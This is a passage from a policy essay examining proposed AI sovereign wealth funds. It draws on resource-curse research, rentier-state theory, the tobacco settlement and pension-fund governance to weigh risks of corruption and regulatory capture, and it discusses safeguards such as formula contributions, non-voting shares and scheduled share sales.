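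The pooled estimates also suggest that oil does less harm than diamonds and precious metals, and that good institutions reduce the harm. *The Paradox of Plenty* (2017), which covers 69 studies and 1,419 estimates, reports a mild curse that is confined to developing countries and disappears where institutions are best.

On this evidence, natural resources do not slow growth in general. They may do so in badly governed and unstable countries, but are unlikely to in stable, rich ones.

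### What the money did in Brazilian towns

Comparisons between countries always leave room for doubt, because Nigeria differs from Norway in far more than its oil. Towns in Brazil make a better comparison because they share national laws and a currency, and some receive much more money than others for reasons outside their control.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas of Brazil that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. Allowing for geography, they found that the two groups looked alike in 1970, before the offshore discoveries. The state-controlled oil company, Petrobras, pays royalties to the towns facing its fields, and in 2000 these came to about 30 percent of revenue in the 25 towns with the most oil per head. According to the 2009 version of the study, the oil itself had no effect on the rest of the local economy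 because it is out at sea, so any changes on land came from the public money.

Local governments with oil reported spending much more on housing, schools, health, transport and payments to households. Caselli and Michaels checked surveys and official records and found that some services had improved a little, others had not changed and a few were slightly worse. Household incomes had barely risen. They call the gap between reported spending and results "missing money" and think embezzlement is the natural explanation. Several of the biggest oil towns had scandals involving their mayors. Some of the money went on jobs. In *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) found that oil royalties greatly increased the number of municipal employees, with no significant gain in education or health services, and gave sitting mayors a large electoral advantage.

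Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, found similar effects without any oil. Brazil's federal government sets its transfers to towns by population bracket, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than a similar town just below it. Brollo and colleagues compared such towns, using the results of random audits of municipal accounts. They found that 10 percent more in transfers:

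- raised the share of towns with any corruption by 4.7 percentage points, and with severe corruption by 7.3 points;
- reduced the share of opposing candidates with a college degree by 2.7 points;
- raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points.

Their explanation is that voters can see the services they get but not what the mayor steals. Stealing 10 from a budget of 100 takes away a tenth of the town's services, but stealing 10 from a budget of 200 takes away only a twentieth, so voters are less likely to notice. Consistent with this, voters punished mayors less for exposed corruption in towns just above a threshold.

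The transfers also did some good. Brollo and colleagues cite a study of the same transfers in the 1980s, which found that towns that received more money spent more on schools and had higher literacy. The Brazilian studies are still the best evidence that a windfall can make government worse, because they compare closely matched towns and the effect does not depend on oil. Their findings would apply to AI money that a national government passed to local governments. They are less informative about a national government that already has auditors, courts and a press watching it.

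### Rulers who need no taxpayers

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states in 1970. Rentier state theory builds on a common account of how parliaments gained power, in which kings who needed money for wars had to ask for taxes from landowners and merchants, who demanded a say in return. By the same reasoning, a ruler with oil income has less need to ask for taxes and so faces less pressure to share power.

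The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Countries that exported more oil were considerably less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not, which suggests that rent matters more than exporting raw materials. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil states kept taxes low and spent heavily to keep people content, they could pay for larger security forces, and their people did not move into the education and industrial work that tend to create demands for democracy.

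Countries with oil might have been undemocratic anyway. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) points out that the theory is about whether Nigeria is less democratic than it would be without oil, not whether it is less democratic than Britain. Researchers usually approximate that comparison by following each country over time and checking whether it becomes less democratic as its oil income rises.

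In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests countries became more democratic. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that studying such a long period hides a change in who received the rent from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of it. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or rewrote the contracts, and after that oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely.

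If Andersen and Ross are right, oil does political harm when the state collects the rent. That is a concern for supporters of an AI fund, because the fund is meant to bring rent to the state. But Andersen and Ross's finding is about dictatorships that did not become democracies, so it is weak evidence that a windfall would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. Norway has had oil wealth for half a century and is still a democracy.

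### Currencies, prices and fights over AI rent

Dutch disease requires export earnings that are large compared with the economy, and few countries earn that much from AI. NVIDIA's worldwide operating income is about 1 percent of American output. By Sachs and Warner's estimates, exports of that size would be associated with annual growth 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points slower, a difference too small to detect. Resource exports averaged 16 percent of output in their sample, and the United States would have to export about $5 trillion of AI a year to match that.

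Taiwan is a better candidate. TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had sales worth more than a tenth of the island's output in 2025, nearly all of them to foreign customers. South Korea, which exports memory chips, comes next. A strong currency could hurt their other manufacturers, as in the example of the pumps. But chip-making is itself highly skilled manufacturing, so a country that specialises in it does not lose the learning that Sachs and Warner worried about.

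The AI industry also competes with other exporters for workers and electricity more directly than the oil industry does. An oil field needs few workers, whereas chip factories and AI developers hire engineers whom other firms want, and data centres use electricity that other factories need. This competition could affect exporters in Ireland or Virginia as well as Taiwan, regardless of the exchange rate.

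A government can relieve pressure on the currency by investing abroad. Norway's fund buys only foreign assets, which sends much of the foreign money from oil back out of the country. A fund that took shares in its own country's AI companies and paid out the income at home would not have this effect.

AI income swings at least as much as oil income. NVIDIA's revenue doubled in a year, and Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss in one quarter. A government that budgeted around such figures would repeat the mistake of oil states that spent as if high prices would last. In a stable country, these swings would cause budget problems but probably wouldn't slow growth. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found harm from volatility mainly in countries that were already volatile, and Sachs and Warner found that the size of export price swings made no significant difference to growth.

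How much people fight over rent depends on how easily they can see it and take it. A small armed group can hold a diamond field and sell the stones. It would gain nothing from seizing a data centre unless it also had engineers, electricity and customers. AI rent is also hard to see, because company accounts mix it with the repayment of research. In a rich country, people would mostly try to capture it by lobbying for subsidies, contracts and exemptions. A public fund would put trillions of dollars under one name with a published balance, which would make the rent easier to fight over but also make theft easier to notice.

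### The intelligence curse

The rentier argument has an AI version that goes further than the original. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argue that AI could give governments and companies the incentives of an oil state, with far higher stakes. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI and robots come to do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people.
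2. States and companies then get most or all of their income from AI.
3. They have invested in people, through schooling for example, largely because people's work brings in money.
4. So once people's work brings in nothing, they will have little reason to go on investing in them.

In an earlier essay, Drago compared artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any work a person can) to coal or oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine, because only very rich organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it. The success of open models weakens this argument for the models themselves, but less so for the chips and power stations needed to run millions of copies. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, adds that AGI would entrench whoever already held power.

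Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a similar argument in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper. If AI displaces workers, they write, states will get most of their revenue from taxing AI capital and will lose their incentive to look after citizens. They propose a token tax, a charge on each unit of text a model processes, that governments would collect where people use the AI. They want governments to pass the tax soon, while governments still have a reason to.

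They also claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers in the Gulf have given their citizens free health care, public jobs and cheap fuel, but little say in how the country is run. This combination is usual in rentier states with a lot of money per head, so a government's generosity would not show that it had escaped the curse.

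Whether AI will replace most work is still unknown. The step from there to revenue is easier to examine. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much people cut their taxable work when the tax goes up. If ε is 0.5 and capital earns a third of output, labour taxes can raise at most half of output. If capital earned 80 percent, they could raise at most 18 percent, less than the roughly one quarter of output that American federal, state and local taxes together take now. The government would then have to rely largely on revenue from capital, whether or not it had a fund. A fund is one way to collect that revenue, so it would not be the cause of the reliance.

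The United States is nowhere near this point. Even the full $350 billion a year promised in the Sanders bill would be little more than 1 percent of output. Norway's fund pays for over a quarter of government spending, yet Norwegians still pay high taxes and vote their governments out.

A token tax has an advantage here that the proposal does not stress. The tax would apply only to final consumption, exempting businesses that use AI to make something else. The state would therefore collect more when ordinary people had money to spend, and would keep a financial interest in their incomes. This holds only while those incomes come from somewhere other than the state.

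### What rich democracies have that oil states lacked

Rich democracies had courts, elections and a free press before any AI windfall, as Norway did before oil. In Mehlum and colleagues' results, countries like these do not suffer the curse. But their model also contains a warning. An economy stays productive if its institutions are better than the threshold

R ÷ (R + P)

where R is resource rent and P is the profit that its businesses would earn if every entrepreneur produced something. (The scale in the model differs from that of the index, so nobody can read a country's safety off the table above.) If rent is a quarter of ordinary profits, the threshold is 0.2. If rent equals ordinary profits, it is 0.5, and if rent is four times as large, it is 0.8. Institutions that coped with Norway's oil might not cope with a much larger rent.

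Norwegians kept working as nurses, teachers and engineers after the country found oil, and the state still needed them. Drago and Laine's argument is about a world where that need disappears, and no oil state has tested it. The history of strong institutions under oil is therefore good evidence about a moderate AI windfall but poor evidence about an economy that runs without workers.

Their third step is the weakest, because rich democracies already spend enormous sums on people who do no paid work. Pensions and health care for the old are among the largest items in the American budget, and retired people get them because they vote and because their children support them. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners' votes carry weight only because the state still depends on its people as a whole, so a government that ignored an election would face strikes and an army that might refuse orders.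 If machines did the work and the policing, it would face neither. The disagreement is over whether legal rights can last after people lose the bargaining power that helped to win them.

The Gulf states offer some evidence that being needed does not always give people power. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, whose economies would stop without them. Yet they have fewer rights than the citizens, whose work the state needs much less. Being needed has given these workers little power because they have not been able to vote, organise freely or easily change employers. That is a reason to pay attention to the rights people hold when AI arrives, and to how hard those rights are to remove.

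Another difference is that an oil state can sell all its oil abroad and stay rich while its own people are poor. Much of the rent from AI comes from customers at home, so AI companies and the treasury would lose money if those customers became too poor to buy.

AI companies' need for customers protects people less than it seems to. A company cannot profit by giving people the money to buy its own products. Suppose it pays someone $1,000, who then spends all of it on AI services that cost $300 to provide. The company gets its $1,000 back but has lost the $300. So no single company has a reason to keep up its customers' incomes, although all of them would benefit if somebody else did. Developers can also sell to foreigners, governments, wealthy owners and other companies, and those sales could keep growing while most households bought less.

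### Whether personal dividends restore accountability

Some economists have proposed that oil states give the money directly to their people. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian suggested this for Nigeria in 2003, arguing that officials cannot steal or waste money they never hold. The idea fits the Brazilian evidence. In Brollo and colleagues' model, voters tolerate theft because they cannot see it. If the law promises everyone $1,000 and a cheque for $800 arrives, everyone can see that $200 is missing. An AI dividend would have the same advantage over an AI fund that paid for general spending, but only for the money paid out as cheques.

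Alaskans closely watch the yearly dividend they receive from the state's Permanent Fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and more than four in five said no. But the state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and voters who protect their dividend may take little interest in how the rest of the oil money is spent. Protecting the dividend can even make government worse if it leads politicians to cut school spending before dividends.

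Paying citizens does not by itself make a government accountable to them. Iran began paying almost every citizen a monthly sum in December 2010, when it raised the price of fuel, and its rulers became no easier to remove. A dividend does not change how much the state needs its people. It may even make them more dependent on the state, since someone who lives mainly on a government payment has more to lose by opposing the government.

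Another proposal is to pay the money out and then tax some of it back. People end up with $700 whether the government pays them $700 or pays them $1,000 and taxes $300, but in the second case they see $300 leaving. There is some evidence that this matters. In an experiment in an Indonesian district, reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler prompted some people to think of the local budget as coming from their taxes and others to think of it as coming from a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against a politician who misused it.

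This would make people more watchful, but it would not give them the leverage over the government that taxpayers once had over kings. A merchant could hide gold or move to another city, and a worker can strike, but people cannot withhold a tax that the government deducts from the cheques it sends them.

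## How a fund changes what developers and governments want

People who live on government payments have little they can withhold from the government, while the companies that supply the money could withhold a lot. An AI fund is therefore at risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it regulates or depends on. Developers could steer the fund by influencing who runs it and how it votes. The fund's income could make the government reluctant to regulate the companies that provide it. Politicians could also use the fund to do favours for friends, donors or voters.

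Each of these can happen without the others. Even if every fund manager were honest, Congress would still lose money when it passed a strict AI law. And politicians could plunder a fund of foreign shares without any developer's help.

### The regulator as shareholder

Most of the critics who wrote about AI funds in 2026 worried about regulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The fund's value rises and falls with the profits of AI companies.
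2. Officials want the fund to do well, because its income goes to voters or to the budget.
3. Some rules that protect the public reduce those profits.
4. So a government with a fund will write fewer such rules, or enforce them less strictly.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier use NVIDIA as an example on Schneier on Security. If the company grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's holding would double in value too, so they expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Ethan Zuckerman argues in Prospect that countries become reluctant to act against a source of their income. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan extends this concern from officials to everybody. He argues that people who think of themselves as investors in AI will overlook lost jobs and dangerous systems, because AI companies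 make more money as they automate more work.

The first premise is true of the Sanders fund by design, since it could hold only AI company shares and never sell them. The amount at stake depends on how much the fund holds. Suppose a new safety rule cuts AI share prices by 10 percent.

| | Public owns 50% | Public owns 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion |
| Loss from the rule | $700 billion | $70 billion |
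| Fall in yearly payments, at a 5% payout | $35 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Fall per person, per year | about $100 | about $10 |

A family of four would lose about $400 a year in one case and $40 in the other. If Congress paid out only the dividends the fund received, perhaps $200 a person under the Sanders bill, the rule would cost each person at most about $20 a year.

If a rule costs shareholders $1.4 trillion, a sensible government would weigh that loss even if it owned no shares. The problem arises when companies gain at other people's expense. Suppose open models from abroad save American customers $100 billion a year and reduce American developers' profits by $80 billion. Banning those models would make the country $20 billion a year poorer, but the fund's half of the profits would rise by $40 billion. The average American would pay about $290 more for AI and gain about $120 through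 the fund. Zuckerman thinks Altman may hope for this kind of ban, on national security grounds.

Competition between American developers raises the same problem. The American Action Forum points out that American law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies. The government could appoint different directors at each company, but they would all represent the same owner. If the government owned half of every developer, it would gain nothing when one won customers from another, and it would lose money when developers cut prices to compete.

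The third premise needs a qualification, because some safety rules protect profits. A fund that can never sell has a financial interest in preventing an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. A disaster that halved AI share prices would cost the fund $3.5 trillion. A rule that costs the fund $700 billion would therefore pay off for it only if the rule lowered the chance of that disaster by at least 20 percentage points. But most people would want the rule for a much smaller reduction, because the fund's finances don't reflect the harm to people.

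### How developers could steer the fund

The President would nominate the seven commissioners of Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed AI fund from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A developer that wanted friendly commissioners could therefore lobby the same politicians it lobbies now.

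AI companies already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, ahead of the 2026 elections. It favours light national rules over differing state laws. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. The same month, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI. The companies spend less on federal lobbying. For 2025, Meta disclosed about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

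These sums are tiny compared with what a law could cost the companies' owners. By the senator's figures, the companies his bill covers are worth $14 trillion, so a rule that cut their value by 10 percent would cost their owners $1.4 trillion. Spending $190 million to stop the rule would pay off if it raised the chance of defeating it by about one in 7,000.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that companies in which the public holds no stake already spend heavily on elections, so the remedy is campaign finance reform. They also note that candidates backed by AI donors lost some primaries this year. Both points are fair. After a levy of half the shares, private owners would also have less reason to pay for lobbying, because half of any gain would go to the fund. But the government would be easier to persuade, because it would receive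 that half.

The fund would also depend heavily on a few companies. If NVIDIA is worth $5 trillion, a half stake would make up more than a third of a $7 trillion fund. A fund that cannot sell its shares is stuck with any company that treats it badly, and it relies on dividends for cash. A large company could use its dividend to bargain with the fund, and a tobacco company once did something similar.

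### The tobacco settlement

In 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the four largest American tobacco companies. The companies agreed to pay the states every year in perpetuity, with about $206 billion due over the first 25 years, according to *Tobacco Settlement*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The payments fall when cigarette sales fall. Haile (2009), in *Sin Taxes*, argues that this link gave the states the same financial interest as the companies.

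By 2008 the states were collecting $8.2 billion a year from the settlement and $15.6 billion from cigarette taxes. A 10 percent fall in smoking would therefore have cost them about $2.4 billion a year, or $8 per American. That is less than a tenth of what a 10 percent fall in AI shares would cost each person under the Sanders bill.

The states also had reason to protect the companies that had settled from competitors that had not. If the settling companies lost enough customers to these competitors, their payments to the states could drop by three times the loss in market share, unless a state had enforced a law that made the competitors set money aside too. Haile reports that the settling companies were trying to recover as much as $5.3 billion from the states. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, a chapter on the settlement, raises the possibility that the settlement's terms reduced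 competition.

The states' interest became visible in 2003, when an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. A company that appeals usually has to post a bond so that the winners can collect if the appeal fails, and Byron set this one at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that the bond might cause it to miss its payment of about $2.5 billion to the states on 15 April. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris* reported that the attorneys general of 37 states asked Byron to lower the bond.

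Five years earlier, many of those states had been suing the company. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, insisted in a statement that she was protecting taxpayers, whose health programmes relied on the money, and not bailing out the tobacco industry. KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments* reported that Matthew Myers, who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, accused Philip Morris of using the payments as a "blackmail threat". Byron reduced the bond the day before the payment was due, and Philip Morris paid. The Illinois Supreme Court later approved a bond of a little over half the original amount, and in 2005 it overturned the verdict.

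Philip Morris then pressed for permanent limits on appeal bonds. Company officials said it might have to default on the settlement unless states passed such limits into law, according to KSL's *Judge Slashes Bond Against Phillip Morris*. About eight states had them at the time of the verdict, by FindLaw's count. More than 40 have them now.

The attorneys general did have a reasonable argument, though, that bankruptcy would also have hurt the smokers who had won the case. California, which stood to lose the most from a missed payment ($330.7 million), did not join the brief, and neither did New York or Illinois (California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*). But California later set a $150 million cap on appeal bonds for companies that had signed the settlement.

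States also kept raising cigarette taxes, 16 of them in 2009 alone. Haile cites estimates that a 10 percent rise in price reduces smoking by only 3 to 6 percent, so a higher tax brings in more money while it improves health. Prevention programmes cost money and reduce revenue, and in 2009 no state funded them at the level federal health officials recommended. A state with no financial interest in tobacco might also have underfunded them, but the pattern fits the critics' argument. It suggests that a government with an AI fund would keep passing rules that bring in revenue and neglect other rules.

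The tobacco settlement also shows how governments can spend long-term income early instead of saving it. It placed no legal limits on how states used the money (Johnson 2013, *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending*). By April 2003, governments in 17 states had sold about $19 billion of bonds backed by future settlement payments (*Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*). The governments got cash immediately, and the bond buyers would receive the tobacco companies' payments for decades. People alive in 2003 thus spent money that would have gone to later generations.

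Haile sees one advantage in these sales. Once investors own the payments, they bear the loss when people smoke less, and the state can fight smoking without hurting its own budget. But Johnson, Kioko and Abbas found in 2013 that states that issued the bonds tended to spend less on fighting smoking. A shortage of money may explain both the bonds and the lower spending.

### Norway's oil licences

Zuckerman and the Schneier on Security essay both cite Norway as a country that protects the industry that made it rich. Its government has promised to develop the oil and gas industry rather than dismantle it, and still issues licences in the Arctic.

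The Norwegian state's interest in drilling comes from its 78 percent tax on oil profits and its direct stakes in the fields, which together were expected to bring in more than $10,000 per Norwegian in 2025. Many Norwegians also work in the industry. The fund is probably not the reason, since it invests only abroad and a new Norwegian oil field does not raise the value of its shares in Apple or Nestlé. Norway would have much the same reason to issue licences if it had no fund and spent all the money at once.

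The example supports a broader claim than the critics make. A state that takes a large part of an industry's profits will want the industry to continue, whether it collects through taxes or shares. A state that depends on this money can still regulate the industry. Norway has charged its offshore producers for their carbon dioxide emissions since 1991, though it has been much slower to limit how much oil they produce.

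### Politicians and other people's money

Norwegian politicians misused oil money before the country had a fund. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, report that the state subsidised failing shipyards in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the state's money for new ventures went to friends or relatives of members of parliament or of the officials who handed it out.

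Bernstein and colleagues then looked for similar favours in 29 sovereign wealth funds, using 2,662 deals from 1984 to 2007. Funds with politicians in their management made 45 percent of their deals at home, compared with 31 percent for the others. They also bought into industries where share prices were higher relative to earnings. Over the next year, that ratio fell by about 4 percent, after adjusting for region and year. When politically managed funds bought into listed companies, the shares returned 16 percent less over six months.

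One reading is that politicians use the fund to prop up local companies, or invest in whatever is popular. But the finding rests on only seven of the 29 funds, the ones with politicians in their management, and four of those were Asian. Bernstein and colleagues knew who ran each fund only as of 2008, and they acknowledge they cannot show what caused the pattern. When they measured success by companies' operating earnings instead of share prices, the results were weak.

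American pension funds provide better evidence. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) examines how public pension funds chose private equity investments, which include stakes in unlisted companies and property. On a board of ten, the return on these investments is 0.9 percentage points a year lower when one trustee is a state official appointed by another official, rather than someone appointed by the plan's members. The gap is 0.5 points if the official sits on the board automatically, as a state treasurer might. Over ten years, $100 grows to $259 at an annual return of 10 percent, but to $239 at 9.1 percent.

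Laws that are often decades old determine who sits on these boards, so poor returns cannot be the reason officials are on them. But states that reserved seats for politicians long ago may differ from other states in ways that affect returns.

The officials had more financial training than most trustees, so ignorance does not explain the result. *How Politicians Hurt Your Public Pension Plan* (Kiger, 2019) reports that boards with more officials invested more in local projects, which did worse. In a $10 billion pension fund, each extra $100,000 in campaign contributions from the finance industry to board members was associated with a return 0.28 percent lower. *The influence of political bias in state pension funds* (Bradley, Pantzalis and Yuan, 2015) found a similar bias in listed shares. State pension funds favoured politically connected companies, especially when more of their trustees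 had political ties, and earned less as a result.

These studies concern bad investment choices, and the Sanders fund would make no investment choices because it would receive its shares automatically and keep them. Politicians would have to do favours through the fund's votes instead, by pressing a company to hire in one state, build in another or buy from a donor. Wilkins and Tucker report that the Trump administration forced U.S. Steel to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months of gaining partial control. They count this as a success, and it was one for the steelworkers. But a president with half the votes in every AI company could also choose which state got a data centre in the month before an election. OpenAI's 5 percent would allow much less of this, though a government that could buy and sell the shares would face the temptations that Andonov and colleagues describe.

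### Why a company would give shares away

OpenAI says it made its offer because people should share directly in the growth AI brings. The company may mean it, but goodwill would also help an industry that Nolan calls unpopular. He thinks a fund would be the greatest public relations coup the industry could hope for. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI's billionaires expect each dollar of shares they give up to return more than a dollar in favourable policy. Zuckerman says 5 percent may be a bargain price for insurance against regulation.

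The gift would cost OpenAI's owners 5 percent of the company, or about $43 billion. Suppose they see a 50 percent chance of a law that would cut the company's value by a fifth. They would break even if the gift lowered that chance to about 26 percent. The Sanders levy would take half of the company, so a smaller reduction in its likelihood would be enough. If the owners put the chance of the levy at 20 percent, the gift would have to lower it to about 10 percent.

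A company would make the gift for this reason alone only if it expected a great deal in return. The $43 billion is more than 300 times what Leading the Future raised in 2025. But campaigns spend a donation within a year or two, while the government's interest in the shares lasts as long as it holds them. The managers who negotiate the gift also bear only part of its cost, and the other shareholders bear the rest.

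OpenAI wants the other leading developers to give 5 percent too, which is a clue to its motive. If OpenAI gave alone, it would be the only developer whose success enriched the Treasury, and it might win government contracts as a result. If everyone gave, no company would have that advantage, but the government would have a reason to treat them all leniently. The request therefore fits an effort to protect the industry better than a plan to beat rivals, though a company that simply thought the arrangement fair might ask for the same thing.

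### The case for a public shareholder

Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research centre, think the critics focus too much on money. They expect the shares to pay only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends, and they consider voting power the main benefit. Nobody elects OpenAI's board, but public directors could reverse a decision to power data centres with gas or to flood the internet with misleading content for quick profit. Shareholders can also act faster than officials who have to write a regulation or win a lawsuit.

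Norway's fund shows that a public investor can have aims besides profit. It uses its votes to limit executive pay and, on the government's instructions, presses companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. But it usually owns a percent or two of a company, and a vote on pay costs it almost nothing. Nobody has seen how it would vote if stopping a product would cost every citizen $100 a year.

A public director on the board could also learn, before any regulator did, that a model had failed a safety test. But ordinary company law requires directors to be loyal to the company and keep its secrets, so the director might be unable to warn anyone. Congress could change that for AI companies. It could also require them to report such tests directly to a regulator, much as bank examiners see a bank's books without owning any of it.

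Wilkins and Tucker admit that the present government might misuse its votes. A cautious administration might always defer to management, and another might use company boards to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee the votes as it oversees regulation. That would help restrain a corrupt president, but Congress would also have an interest in the payout, because its members would decide how to spend it.

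Defenders of public stakes can also say that a government already depends on company profits through taxes. If federal tax takes 14.5 percent of AI profits, the effective rate Nayebi used, then the government's claim on companies worth $14 trillion is worth about $2.4 trillion. A safety rule that cut profits by a tenth would cost the government about $240 billion. A 5 percent stake would raise that loss to about $310 billion, and a 50 percent stake to about $940 billion. So this argument works fairly well for OpenAI's offer, which adds less than a third to the government's existing interest, but not for the Sanders levy, which would make that interest nearly four times as large.

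The critics' proposals have a milder form of the same problem. Nolan wants to regulate AI companies and tax them heavily. Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer to tax the energy data centres use or the text models produce. Each tax would give the government a reason to want more of whatever it taxed, as cigarette taxes did. But a government that loses revenue to a safety rule can raise the tax rate the following year, while a shareholder has to wait for profits to recover. Lost tax revenue also shows up slowly, in a budget few people read. Share prices fall on the day a rule is announced, and under the Sanders bill everyone in the country would receive a smaller cheque within about a year.

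## Protecting a fund from lobbying and from politicians

If the government held no AI shares, a safety rule could not shrink everyone's cheque within a year. Selling the shares is one of several safeguards that lawmakers could build into a fund, most of which have been tried by some government. They cover what money comes in, what the fund may own, who runs it, how much it pays out and how a later legislature can change the rules, and a lobbyist or politician could exploit a weakness in any one of these.

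### Money coming in

When officials negotiate each company's contribution, the company can ask for something in return. A formula set by law leaves less to negotiate, but the legislature can change or repeal it.

The Canadian province of Alberta set up its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976 and put 30 percent of its income from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources into it. During the recession of the early 1980s the government halved the share and began to spend the fund's investment income. In 1987, after the oil price had collapsed, it stopped the payments. The fund held a little over C$12 billion then and about C$16 billion in 2012, which was worth less after inflation. By then Norway, which made its first payment 20 years after Alberta's fund began, had saved about 40 times as much. Norway also earned more from its oil, so discipline doesn't explain the whole gap. But Alberta's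 politicians stunted the fund legally, by changing the rules when money was short and not restoring them when it was plentiful. In 2025 the province promised to build the fund up to C$250 billion by 2050.

S. 4825, the Sanders bill, would require each covered company to hand over half of its shares, or 60 percent if it first tried to hand over too few. Once that rate was law, companies would have more to gain by arguing about which businesses are covered than about the rate. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold for AI models every year, so a developer near the threshold could keep half its stock by persuading the Treasury to raise it. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and would want to leave their most valuable assets in the part that owes no shares.

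The levy might also fail in court. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned in August that companies or their shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional.

A voluntary donation avoids that risk, but no formula sets its size. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range under discussion as 1 to 5 percent. For OpenAI, the two ends differ by about $34 billion, and the company would settle the amount in private with an administration that also awards contracts and decides how strictly to regulate AI.

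A cash tax set by law is harder to trade for favours, and it gives the fund money it can invest anywhere. The state would still want AI companies to be profitable, as it does with any company it taxes, but it would not own part of any developer. But a tax on profits would raise little from developers while they are losing money, so most of the early revenue would come from NVIDIA and other suppliers.

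### What the fund may own

Shares without votes would stop politicians from using a company's annual meeting to do favours, but politicians could still put pressure on its managers. After the Treasury rescued General Motors in 2009, it owned about 61 percent of the company and promised to vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors. Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the bailout money, still persuaded GM to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Congress then gave a right to arbitration to car dealers that GM and Chrysler were dropping.

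When the US government took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most questions. A voting bloc like that gives the public no control and protects managers from other shareholders. Non-voting shares would favor neither the managers nor the other shareholders.

Even if its shares carried no votes, the government would lose money when AI share prices fell, so only selling the shares reduces its financial interest in going easy on AI companies. Suppose the Sanders fund sold a tenth of its original holding every year and put the money into a broad mix of investments, with a quarter of the money going to companies that depend on AI. A safety rule that cut AI share prices by 10 percent would cost each American about $100 a year at the start and about $25 once the sales were complete.

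A fixed timetable protects the sale of the fund's shares from lobbying. If managers could choose when to sell, companies would lobby for delay in every slump, and politicians might want a large sale before an election. But buyers who know that sales are coming will pay less, and selling a tenth of a $7 trillion fund each year would put $700 billion of shares on the market. Selling a tenth of OpenAI's proposed 5 percent each year would put about $4 billion on the market, which investors could absorb easily. Selling AI shares would also give up some of the insurance they offer if machines take people's jobs. S. 4825 has no timetable for sales.

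Norway avoids favours to local companies by investing only abroad. This would cost an American fund more, since American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets, and foreign funds are moving towards them. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) reports that the United States received about 28 percent of the funds' disclosed direct investments in 2021 and over 41 percent in 2025. A ban on American shares would reduce the conflict of interest further, but voters might ask why their money was paying for factories in Germany.

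A limit on how much of each company the fund can own is easier to defend. Norway's fund may hold no more than 10 percent of the voting shares of a listed company, so it never controls one. Norges Bank advised against a different limit, on how much of the fund one company can make up. The ownership limit has not kept politics out altogether. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions of companies on ethical grounds while a committee reviewed the guidelines. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the old rules might force the fund to sell some of the largest American technology companies.

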